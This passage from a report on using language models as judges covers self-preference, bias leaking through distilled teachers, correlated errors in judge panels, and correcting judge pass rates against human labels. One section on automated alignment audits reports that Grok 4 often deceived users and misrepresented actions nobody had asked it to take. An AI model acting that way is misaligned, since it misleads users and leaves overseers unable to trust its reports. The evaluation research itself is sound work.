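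The exact figures depend on the test. With the Mistral students, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard rose from 28.7% to 38.7% when the researchers reworded the judges' prompts. Smaller students tended to have higher scores, though not consistently, which is a problem for teams that fine-tune small models to save money. The score was 26.8% for a Llama 3 student with one billion parameters and 23.4% for one with eight billion.

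The judges were little better than chance at identifying their students' answers. A small trained classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, where guessing would give about 33%. The teachers had evidently left traces in the text, but asking a judge whether it recognises its student won't reveal the problem.

### How closely the judge and the teacher are related

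Li and colleagues varied the relation using only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, a pair with a high score to begin with.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Judge taught the writer, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Judge taught the writer, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

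In the two inheritance tests, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's outputs wrote answers used to train a fresh Mistral model, which GPT-4o then judged. The extra model between GPT-4o and the model it judged barely reduced the bias. A team that fine-tunes on a public dataset should therefore find out which model wrote the dataset and what that model was trained on.

For the same series, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. If both judges favor their own family's students equally, a score of 8.9% amounts to 4 or 5 points each. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found same-family preferences of a similar size, 3.4 to 8.4 points, when models from four open families judged answers from their own family. It also found that when one judge's support for different families was compared, the apparent bias mostly reflected which family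 was strongest. A measure should therefore keep the graded model fixed and change the judge, as the leakage score does.

The judges from the older series were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Their low score isn't a reason to grade with an old model, because it may partly reflect weaker judging. A judge that chooses erratically gives every student a win rate near 50%.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and learning from verdicts

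The bias also depended on how the students used the teacher's output:

| Use of the teacher's output | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on its answers | 23.6% |
| Preference training on its choices between two answers | 5.2% |
| Four of its answers as examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

A developer who only prompts a model can therefore include a few sample replies from GPT in the prompt with little risk that a GPT judge will score the output higher because of them. If the model is from the judge's family, the usual family preference still applies.

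She may also tune the prompt until the judge's score rises. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) did this automatically with judges from one family, then checked the result with Claude Opus 4.8, which is from another. On 12 new tasks, the tuned prompt raised the score by 0.069 with the original judges and by 0.129 with Claude. The original judges were more lenient, but the improvement was not an artifact of their scoring. Twelve tasks are too few to read much into the difference between the two gains.

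A developer who fine-tunes on a teacher model's outputs has to treat the teacher as part of the system under test. Li and colleagues replaced part of the teacher's answers with human-written text or with answers from various other models. The judge's bias grew with the teacher's share of the data, and they found no safe threshold.

The shop should also keep the teacher's replies out of its answer keys. If GPT wrote both the training replies and the answer keys, the student gets credit for imitating GPT even when an unrelated judge grades it. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), which distilled small models to summarise and classify articles, avoided this by having judges from outside the teacher's and student's families grade against the full article. The shop can similarly have its judge grade replies against the returns policy.

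Preference training leaked much less style, but training on a judge's verdicts can pass on its mistakes. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models in 814 runs to answer factual questions or abstain, using a judge's verdicts as the reward in some runs. When the judge wrongly rewarded a single answer, the model memorised it for that question only, but mistakes about a whole kind of question spread to new questions of that kind. One judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model trained on its verdicts refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals.

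This loss did not show up in overall accuracy or abstention rates. In the shop's case, an assistant trained on the outputs of a judge that counts from delivery could learn to do the same, and the judge would then pass the resulting replies.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a judge's scores can pass on preferences unrelated to the task. They gave a judge a favourite animal and had it score lists of invented words or numbers written by a student built on the same model. The student's preference shifted slightly towards that animal in 17 of the 46 valid set-ups. They detected no transfer when the judge came from another family. The students were very small models, so it is unclear how much this matters for larger ones.

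### Removing style and calibrating the judge

Style explains a good part of the leakage. Before the judges compared the students' answers, Li and colleagues had Qwen3 8B rewrite them to remove style, format or wording while keeping the content. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge in this test.

| Answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama 3.3 and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% |
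| Without their style | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Without their format | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Without their wording | 11.2% | 18.2% |

Rewriting halved the score for one pair and reduced it by less than a quarter for the other. Rewriting is also risky for the shop, because a rewrite that changes "purchase" to "delivery" would alter the answer being evaluated.

A further test used human labels. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers in which one came from a model trained on GPT outputs, such as Vicuna, and compared a judge's errors in each direction:

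error bias = share of the related model's losses that the judge called wins − share of its wins that the judge called losses

In a hypothetical example, people prefer the answer from the system unrelated to the judge in 100 pairs and the answer from the related system in another 100. The judge gets 30 of the first 100 pairs wrong and 12 of the second 100, so its error bias is 18 percentage points. A judge that errs equally often in both groups has an error bias of zero, however many mistakes it makes.

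| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Telling the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| Correction that depends on the context | 7.3 |

Both methods estimate the judge's bias from comparisons held out from the test, then adjust its verdicts. Using a single correction for all comparisons made the results worse. The successful method estimated the bias from held-out comparisons similar to the one being judged. A shop that tries this would need examples from its own support conversations, since a judge's bias on general chat may differ from its bias on refunds.

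Paraphrasing failed here, even though rewriting had helped in the other test. That test measured agreement between two judges, which can rise without either judge agreeing more with people.

### Tests on newer models

Li and colleagues' main judges were models from 2024 that chose between two answers. Rubrics reduced self-preference in Pombal and colleagues' experiments, so leakage may also be weaker when a judge checks yes-or-no criteria, but the leakage experiments didn't test that.

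*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models show this bias when they score one answer at a time. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 coaching conversations for dental hygiene students, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B and Granite 4.1 8B on sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,800 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then scored the fine-tuned models' replies to 200 held-out scenarios on seven criteria. If Claude favoured models trained on Claude's text, its scores should have risen relative to GPT's as the training set grew.

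No criterion showed this in both students. On correctness, Claude's lead over GPT grew from 0.059 to 0.168 for the Qwen student but shrank from 0.200 to 0.148 for the Granite student. Of the 14 comparisons, three changed clearly in the predicted direction and six in the opposite direction.

This is weak evidence that the problem has gone away. Even the smallest training set consisted entirely of Claude's text, so a bias that had fully developed by 1,000 examples wouldn't grow with more data. No expert graded the replies, so there is no independent check on either judge's scores.

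### Teachers that nobody disclosed

The shop knows about its own distillation, but it may not know about any that the maker of its open model did earlier. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method that laboratories routinely apply to their own models. But it accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

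The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the same accusation against Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They allege that in late 2025 Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 outputs to improve its models' customer service dialogue, among other skills. If so, a shop that uses a Claude or GPT judge to evaluate a recent Qwen assistant may be using related models, even if the shop itself hasn't distilled anything.

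These are one side's accusations in a trade dispute, and some details can't be right. The advisory says DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, before either model was released. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic estimates that new defences have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. These defences may limit future copying, but they don't change models already in use.

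### Tracing a teacher

*Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that comparing a student model's text with that of five possible teacher models, whether by shared words or by similar meaning, did not reliably reveal which one had taught it.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from each candidate teacher and measure how predictable both versions find them:

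score = log perplexity for the earlier version − log perplexity for the current version

A high score means the candidate's text has become more predictable to the model since the earlier version, and the candidate with the highest score is the most likely teacher. This method picked the right teacher out of four for all 19 students the researchers had trained themselves. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for seven public models known to have learned from it. In one test, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher, which adds to the doubt about looking for a bias that grows only after the first thousand examples.

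The method works less well for the shop's question, which is whether there was an undisclosed teacher at all. When Rawat and colleagues tested teachers that they had not used to set the detection threshold, the method was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They could also no longer identify DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher when they used only its final answers, without its reasoning. Vendors such as OpenAI usually hide their models' full reasoning, so the method is likely to work poorly on the teachers that the shop would most want to rule out.

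*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) describes a way for a teacher model's owner to choose the model's words so that a student trained on them carries a detectable mark. This helps a vendor pursue anyone who copies its model, but a company using the vendor's model can't add such a mark to text the vendor has already used for training.

The shop can record which models wrote its own training data and ask its supplier which models wrote the supplier's. If the supplier doesn't answer, the shop should treat the relation between the system and the judge as unknown. It can measure the judge's false pass rate whether or not the supplier answers.

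## Using another vendor's judge or several judges

If the shop's assistant runs on GPT, the obvious precaution is a judge from another company, such as Claude. This removes a GPT judge's preference for its own family, provided neither model was trained on the other's outputs. It doesn't catch mistakes that both models make. GPT and Claude were probably both trained on thousands of policies that count from delivery, so either might accept a reply that does the same. How much an unrelated judge helps depends on how often models from different companies make the same mistakes.

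### Mistakes that models have in common

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used answers from more than 350 models on two public leaderboards. On Helm, each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Pairs of the 71 models there agreed about 60% of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, pairs of the 349 models agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

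Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong options look plausible to everyone. But a judge that picks the same wrong option as the assistant can't help the shop catch that error, whatever the reason for the match.

Kim and colleagues also used a regression to find out which pairs agree most. For Helm, its coefficients give these predictions:

| Pair of models | Agreement on joint errors |
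|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 60% |
| Same company, average accuracy | 62% |
| Different companies, both one standard deviation more accurate | 74% |

A shared company added only 2 points to the agreement between models, while higher accuracy added 14. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company added about 7 points, a shared architecture 8, and the same rise in accuracy only 5. On both leaderboards, though, most of the agreement was present even between models that shared neither a company nor an architecture.

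Models from different companies can also have an undisclosed link. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

The researchers then used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and counted other models' answers as correct if they matched the judge's. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially related ones, and understated the accuracy of stronger models.

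A hypothetical test of 100 questions shows why. The judge knows 80 of the answers. A weaker system gets 60 of those right and everything else wrong. On the 20 questions that both get wrong, they give the same wrong answer 12 times. The judge accepts those 12, so the system scores 72 instead of 60. A stronger system gets the judge's 80 right and 10 more. The judge marks those 10 wrong but accepts 6 of the system's 10 wrong answers, for a score of 86 instead of 90. The measured gap between the systems is therefore 14 points instead of 30. A shop whose assistant has overtaken its judge could improve the assistant and see little change in the score.

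These judges only supplied their own answers, which amounts to grading with an unchecked answer key written by a model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) instead tested judges that read the replies. Nine judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families marked 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. The same questions in multiple-choice form showed how accurate each model was and which models made similar mistakes.

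Plain agreement is a poor measure of similarity between accurate models. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A better measure is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two models agree on 91% of questions, this gives 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues used a refined version that also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was. The simple version is enough for a team comparing two judges' pass-or-fail verdicts.

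All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice test, 51% to 41%.

Goel and colleagues say they can't prove causation because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it worse. They also compared 130 models with others of about the same ability from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that has continued since 2025, changing vendors protects the shop less than it used to.

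### How many votes a panel is worth

A developer who doesn't trust any one judge can use several and take a majority vote. If the judges' mistakes were independent, a few more judges would make the verdict much more reliable. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how far real judges fall short of this, using a formula from survey sampling:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

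Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The panel is worth k independent judges if r is 0 and one judge if r is 1.

Nine judges from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The average correlation was 0.39. For three judges and for nine, the formula gives

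3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.39) = 1.69

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.18

Six extra judges add the equivalent of half an independent vote. Adding more can't raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6 independent votes, unless the new judges make different mistakes.

Pairing models from different vendors lowered the correlation only slightly. Pairs from the same family averaged about 0.44, and pairs from different families averaged 0.39. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average to 0.46.

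Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the exercise with 32 judges in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* and got 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on three sets of language questions. A different panel of 32 was worth 1.68 effective votes on a test of whether online comments were toxic. The count depends on the purpose, and for estimating how human opinion divides on an item, the 32 judges in the language tests were worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people.

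Kohli also compared the majority vote with the most accurate single judge:

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better reply (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On the first set, nine independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. Excluding one unstable method, more complex ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, recovered at most 11% of the shortfall on any task.

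These results make panels look worse than they are, because the sentence pairs are often ambiguous and some "errors" are readings that a large minority of people share. Even independent human votes correlate on such items. Their correlation works out at 0.08 to 0.16 from Kohli's figures, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models on the three language tasks. So ambiguity explains some of the models' correlation but not most of it. On the 179 pairs in the first set where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

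The other is that a developer can identify the best judge only after people have labelled the answers. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on the first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first set, so a judge picked at random would, on average, have scored 4.5 points lower than the panel.

### The case for panels

The idea of a panel comes from Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. At Cohere, they combined three small models from different families, including the company's own Command R, and compared the panel with GPT-4. The judges checked answers to factual questions against a human-written reference. The table shows agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa:

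| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of the last three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost a seventh to an eighth as much. GPT-4's prompt accounted for part of the gap. Telling the model not to overthink raised its agreement on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, still below the panel's. The panel also judged different systems more evenly. On harder HotpotQA questions, the gaps between its scores and human scores varied least across systems, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

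Verga and colleagues' panel beat its best member on two of three sets, though only by 0.014 and 0.004, and Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel on the third. Kohli reconciles the two studies by saying that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, but their table lists every member. The two studies' results are closer than they seem, because in both, a panel of similarly good judges does about as well as its best member. A panel falls behind its best member when that judge is much better than the rest, as Claude was on Kohli's second set.

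Pombal and colleagues tested whether a panel also reduces self-preference. They took a majority vote among five judges from five families and recalculated their ratio of false pass rates, where 1 means no self-preference. These are the results for programming:

| Model whose programs were judged | Ratio when it judged alone | Ratio with the committee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
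| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The ratio fell clearly for four of the five. Most of the ratios also fell on IFEval's simple instructions, but no individual change was statistically significant.

The five judges together still passed GPT-5's failed programs about four times as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so whenever a failed program passed, at least two other judges had accepted it. The remaining gap is therefore probably not just due to GPT-5 favoring its own work. Its programs may contain faults that are hard to see, or that several judges overlook in the same way. There is some evidence for shared oversights, because on tests that every model's program had failed, the five judges agreed more than chance would predict about which programs to pass.

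Pombal and colleagues conclude that having good judges on a committee matters more than having judges from different model families, but their regression doesn't support this. It predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio for their joint vote, and that average was higher for committees of more accurate judges.

Li, Yu and Li give better evidence on which judges to include. They checked every possible panel of five or seven among their 32 judges. On all four tasks, some panels were both more accurate and more varied in their errors than the panel of top scorers. Replacing one or two top scorers with judges ranked 15th or lower was enough to achieve this, because the strongest models largely duplicated one another. The swaps that added the most variety raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 points, and some of that gain may be luck because the researchers chose and scored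 the panels on the same items.

### Why a panel can help and still miss the same mistakes

A majority vote cancels a mistake that only one judge makes and keeps a mistake that most of them make. Recall the invented example in which 20 of the assistant's 100 replies are wrong, a related judge passes 12 of them and an unrelated judge passes 4. Suppose the shop now uses a GPT judge, a Claude judge and a Mistral judge together:

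| Wrong replies | GPT judge | Claude judge | Mistral judge | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 that count from delivery | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 8 written in GPT's style | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 1 with an invented condition | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 1 that promises store credit | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 7 with obvious mistakes | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The panel passes 4 wrong replies, a third as many as the GPT judge alone but the same number as the Claude judge alone. Someone studying self-preference would call the reduction from the GPT judge a success, but adding more judges will not catch the first three replies if every judge counts from delivery.

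The information judges receive also matters. The judges tested by Kohli and by Goel and colleagues had to rely on their own reading of the sentences. Verga and colleagues gave their judges a correct reference answer, and nearly all of those judges agreed closely with people. A checked answer key with "no refund" as the answer can correct the mistake in the first row for all three judges at once, which adding another judge cannot do.

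The voting rule also needs some care if the judges give scores. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) shows that a single faulty judge can distort an average without limit. A scale from 1 to 5 limits the distortion, but scores of 4, 4 and 1 still average 3, while their median is 4. With pass-or-fail verdicts, a faulty judge contributes only one vote.

### How automated alignment audits choose their judges

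Model developers face the same choice. In an automated alignment audit, one model puts another into invented situations to see whether it deceives users, helps with crimes or misbehaves in other ways. A judge model then scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used its open-source audit tool, Petri, to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) spreads these jobs across models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each played the user and simulated the tools in 181 scenarios, producing 362 transcripts per tested model. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each scored every transcript, for 1,086 scores per model. According to *Petri*, an online summary of the tool, Anthropic kept this pattern with newer models when it later audited Claude Mythos Preview.

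Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out best overall, but one was a judge and the other was closely related to one. Grok 4, which deceived users unusually often, had no model from its family on the panel. The ranking may well be right, since Anthropic's staff read Grok 4's transcripts and found that it repeatedly took actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them. But averaging three judges' scores only dilutes each judge's preference for its own family. Separate scores from each judge would show whether the order depends on which model is judging. Anthropic treats the scores as meaningful mainly in comparison with one another, because the absolute values depend on which scenarios are in the set.

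Its other tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), takes the opposite approach. It writes scenarios for one chosen behaviour, plays them out and scores them. The published results on 16 models all used Claude Opus 4.1 as the evaluator, but Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues also examined what happens with other models in these roles.

To compare judges, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models score them. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. Most of the others were acceptable, though o4-mini and gpt-oss-120b did poorly. The researchers acknowledge that the Claude models had an advantage, because they had refined the judge's instructions by correcting Claude's mistakes. A team that tunes its judge prompt on one model and then tries another will also make the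 second model look worse than it is.

Judges also differed in consistency. When each scored the same transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied a good deal. Consistent scores can still be wrong, but a judge whose scores vary needs to score each reply several times.

Changing the model that played out the scenarios could matter just as much. In one test, the researchers instructed a model to become increasingly peppy and used Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge throughout. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the instructed model scored about 1 point higher than the same model without the instruction. When the other models ran them, it scored about 6 points higher. Using several judges can't make up for a simulated user that never provokes the fault.

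### Choosing for the returns assistant

The shop should start with one strong judge from a model family unrelated to its assistant's. This needs only one call per verdict and removes the most obvious source of favouritism. One judge is enough if it passes few of the replies that people have marked as wrong.

A panel makes more sense when the shop is comparing versions built on GPT, Claude and Gemini, because a judge from any of those families is related to one of the candidates. Judges from outside all three families would be best. If they aren't good enough, the shop can use one judge from each candidate's family and report their scores both separately and combined. Three judges are usually enough, since the next six added little in Kohli's experiment.

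The third option is to have a person read the replies the judges disagree about. In the table above, the Claude and Mistral judges disagree about two wrong replies. If a person settles those two, only the three wrong replies that count from delivery go undetected. Adding the GPT judge would raise the number of disagreements to ten and still miss the same three, so a judge related to the assistant adds reading here without catching any more errors.

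Judges also disagree about good replies, which can leave a person with many cases to read. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs in the first set and right on 90.9% of those. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Having a person read all 681 disputed pairs would have caught about 90% of the panel's errors. Two judges checking a short returns policy should disagree much less often. A cheaper method, which *Who judges the judges?* (2026) attributes to Jung and colleagues, passes a case to a stronger judge when the first has low confidence in its verdict. It won't catch a mistake that both judges make with high confidence.

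With only 123 test questions, the shop can use two unrelated judges and have a person settle their disagreements. The second judge should make different mistakes from the first, which the shop can check on replies that people have already graded. The person should also read a random sample of the replies that both judges passed, because disagreements won't reveal bad replies that both judges missed.

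## Checking the judge against human labels and correcting the score

Whichever judge the shop chooses, it can learn how often the judge is wrong only by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's. The shop can estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set, which contains replies that people have labelled and the judge has graded. It can then use those rates to correct the pass rate for thousands of replies that nobody has read.

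### Collecting the labels

Suppose the assistant has been live for some months, and the shop is choosing between a version built on GPT and one built on Claude. Its judge is a GPT model. The shop runs both versions on 2,400 customer messages, which produces more replies than staff can read, so it labels some of them as follows:

1. The shop draws 400 messages at random and takes both versions' replies to each.
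2. It shuffles the replies and hides which version wrote them and what the judge decided.
3. Someone who knows the policy marks each reply as good or bad, using the same criteria as the judge. A second person independently labels some of the same replies.
4. The shop compares the labels with the judge's verdicts, separately for each version.

Staff have to check a random sample of replies, because if they checked only the replies that the judge had failed, they would never find the bad ones it had passed.

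The shop should tune the judge prompt on one set of labelled replies, then stop changing it and measure its error rates on another set. Suppose the shop instead used the same 20 bad replies to choose among 20 prompts and to measure the chosen prompt's specificity, and each prompt would catch 70% of bad replies in the long run. If the prompts' results were independent, there would be about an even chance that at least one prompt caught 18 or more of the 20 by luck. The shop would then credit that prompt with a specificity of at least 90%. Both versions' replies to a message should go in the same set.

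### Labellers who see a model's answer

Staff could instead see the judge's verdicts and correct the mistakes, which may seem quicker. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this kind of help with 410 annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). In the main experiment, the annotators marked which of 20 themes appeared in excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 vaccination, with five people per excerpt. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B.

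The suggestions saved no time, but the annotators largely adopted them. A majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could see those labels. The researchers then graded GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using F1, a score that combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its labels were the same both times.

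Agreement among annotators would not have revealed the problem. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, which a team could easily mistake for a sign of more reliable labels. The themes were open to interpretation and the annotators were crowdworkers, so someone applying a written refund rule might be better at resisting wrong suggestions, but the shop loses nothing by hiding the judge's verdicts from that person.

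A model's verdict can still help after a person has labelled an example. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels what a text reveals about its speaker, showed annotators the model's output only after their first judgement, and the model had identified some examples that they had overlooked. A team that does this should keep the first labels and also recheck some replies on which the person and the judge agreed, because rechecking only the disagreements can move the labels closer to the judge's verdicts.

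### Error rates for each version

In this invented example, people find both versions equally good:

| | GPT version | Claude version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that people marked good | 280 | 280 |
| Good replies that the judge passed | 266 | 266 |
| Replies that people marked bad | 120 | 120 |
| Bad replies that the judge passed | 48 | 24 |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.80 |

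Each version gives a good reply 70% of the time. The judge passes 314 of the GPT version's 400 replies (78.5%) and 290 of the Claude version's (72.5%), so its raw scores put the GPT version 6 points ahead even though the two are equally good.

To allow for differences in difficulty, the shop looks at the 60 messages on which people failed both replies:

| | Judge passed the Claude reply | Judge failed the Claude reply |
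|---|---|---|
| Judge passed the GPT reply | 8 | 16 |
| Judge failed the GPT reply | 4 | 32 |

The judge wrongly passed 24 of the 60 GPT replies (40%) and 12 of the 60 Claude replies (20%). Only the 20 messages with different verdicts contribute to the gap. With b = 16, c = 4 and n = 60, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(b − c) ÷ n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n = 0.20 ± 0.14

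The judge's false pass rate is therefore about 6 to 34 percentage points higher for the model from its own family. The shop can be fairly confident that there is a gap, but not about its size. The correction doesn't depend on what causes the gap.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Many teams report only how often the judge agrees with people, which here is 84.5% for the GPT version and 90.5% for the Claude version. These rates are less impressive than they look, because a judge that passed every reply would agree with people on 70% of them. If the assistant improved until 95% of its replies were good, that judge's agreement would rise to 95%.

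Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance, which for the GPT version would be 0.70 × 0.785 + 0.30 × 0.215 = 61.4%. The judge's kappa on this version is therefore

(0.845 − 0.614) ÷ (1 − 0.614) = 0.60

For the Claude version it is 0.77, and for a judge that passes everything it is 0.

Kappa also depends on the share of replies that are good. If the GPT version improved to 95% good replies and the judge's error rates stayed the same, agreement would rise to 93.3% but kappa would fall to 0.44. The shop should therefore report sensitivity and specificity alongside agreement or kappa.

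*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) compared several ways of checking whether the films, toys and businesses that models recommend exist in a catalogue. Against 201 human labels, a rule that always answered "yes" had a higher F1 than exact matching (0.782 versus 0.656), but the rule's kappa was 0. The chosen judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a kappa of 0.747. It wrongly accepted 8 items and wrongly rejected 16. Because these errors partly cancelled out, its estimate of the share of items in the catalogue was only 4 points too low. The same judge could be much further off with a different mix of items.

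A judge that usually agrees with people can also rank systems in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge that agrees with people on 85% of outputs can score one system 15 percentage points too high and another 15 points too low. In the worst case, two systems' true pass rates must differ by more than 30 points before its ranking is guaranteed to be correct.

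### Correcting the pass rate

The judge's raw pass rate includes the good replies it rightly passes and the bad ones it wrongly passes:

raw rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

For the GPT version, this is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.785. In practice, the shop knows the raw rate and wants the true one, so it rearranges the equation:

true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

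With each version's own error rates, the false lead disappears:

- GPT version: (0.785 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.385 ÷ 0.55 = 70%
- Claude version: (0.725 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.525 ÷ 0.75 = 70%

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues adapted it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026). They point out that raw scores can also be too low. When almost every reply is good, the judge can wrongly fail more good replies than it wrongly passes bad ones. With these error rates, that happens when the true share of good replies is above 89% for the GPT version and 80% for the Claude version.

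Lee and colleagues tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used a tenth of the human votes for calibration and estimated the win rates of six models on the rest. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which would often be too wide to separate two similar versions of an assistant.

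The correction is least reliable when the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. The judge then passes good and bad replies at almost the same rate, so the formula divides by a number close to zero and magnifies every error in the estimates. Too few labels can also produce impossible results. Ravikumar had only three labelled films that were missing from the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates for films came out below zero.

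### Sharing error rates between versions

To save labels, the shop might calculate one specificity for both versions. The judge passed 72 of the 240 bad replies, so the pooled specificity is 0.70. The corrected rates are then

- GPT version: (0.785 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.65 = 74.6%
- Claude version: (0.725 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.65 = 65.4%

The false lead has grown from 6 points to 9 because dividing both raw rates by the same 0.65 widens the gap between them by about half, whether or not the gap is real.

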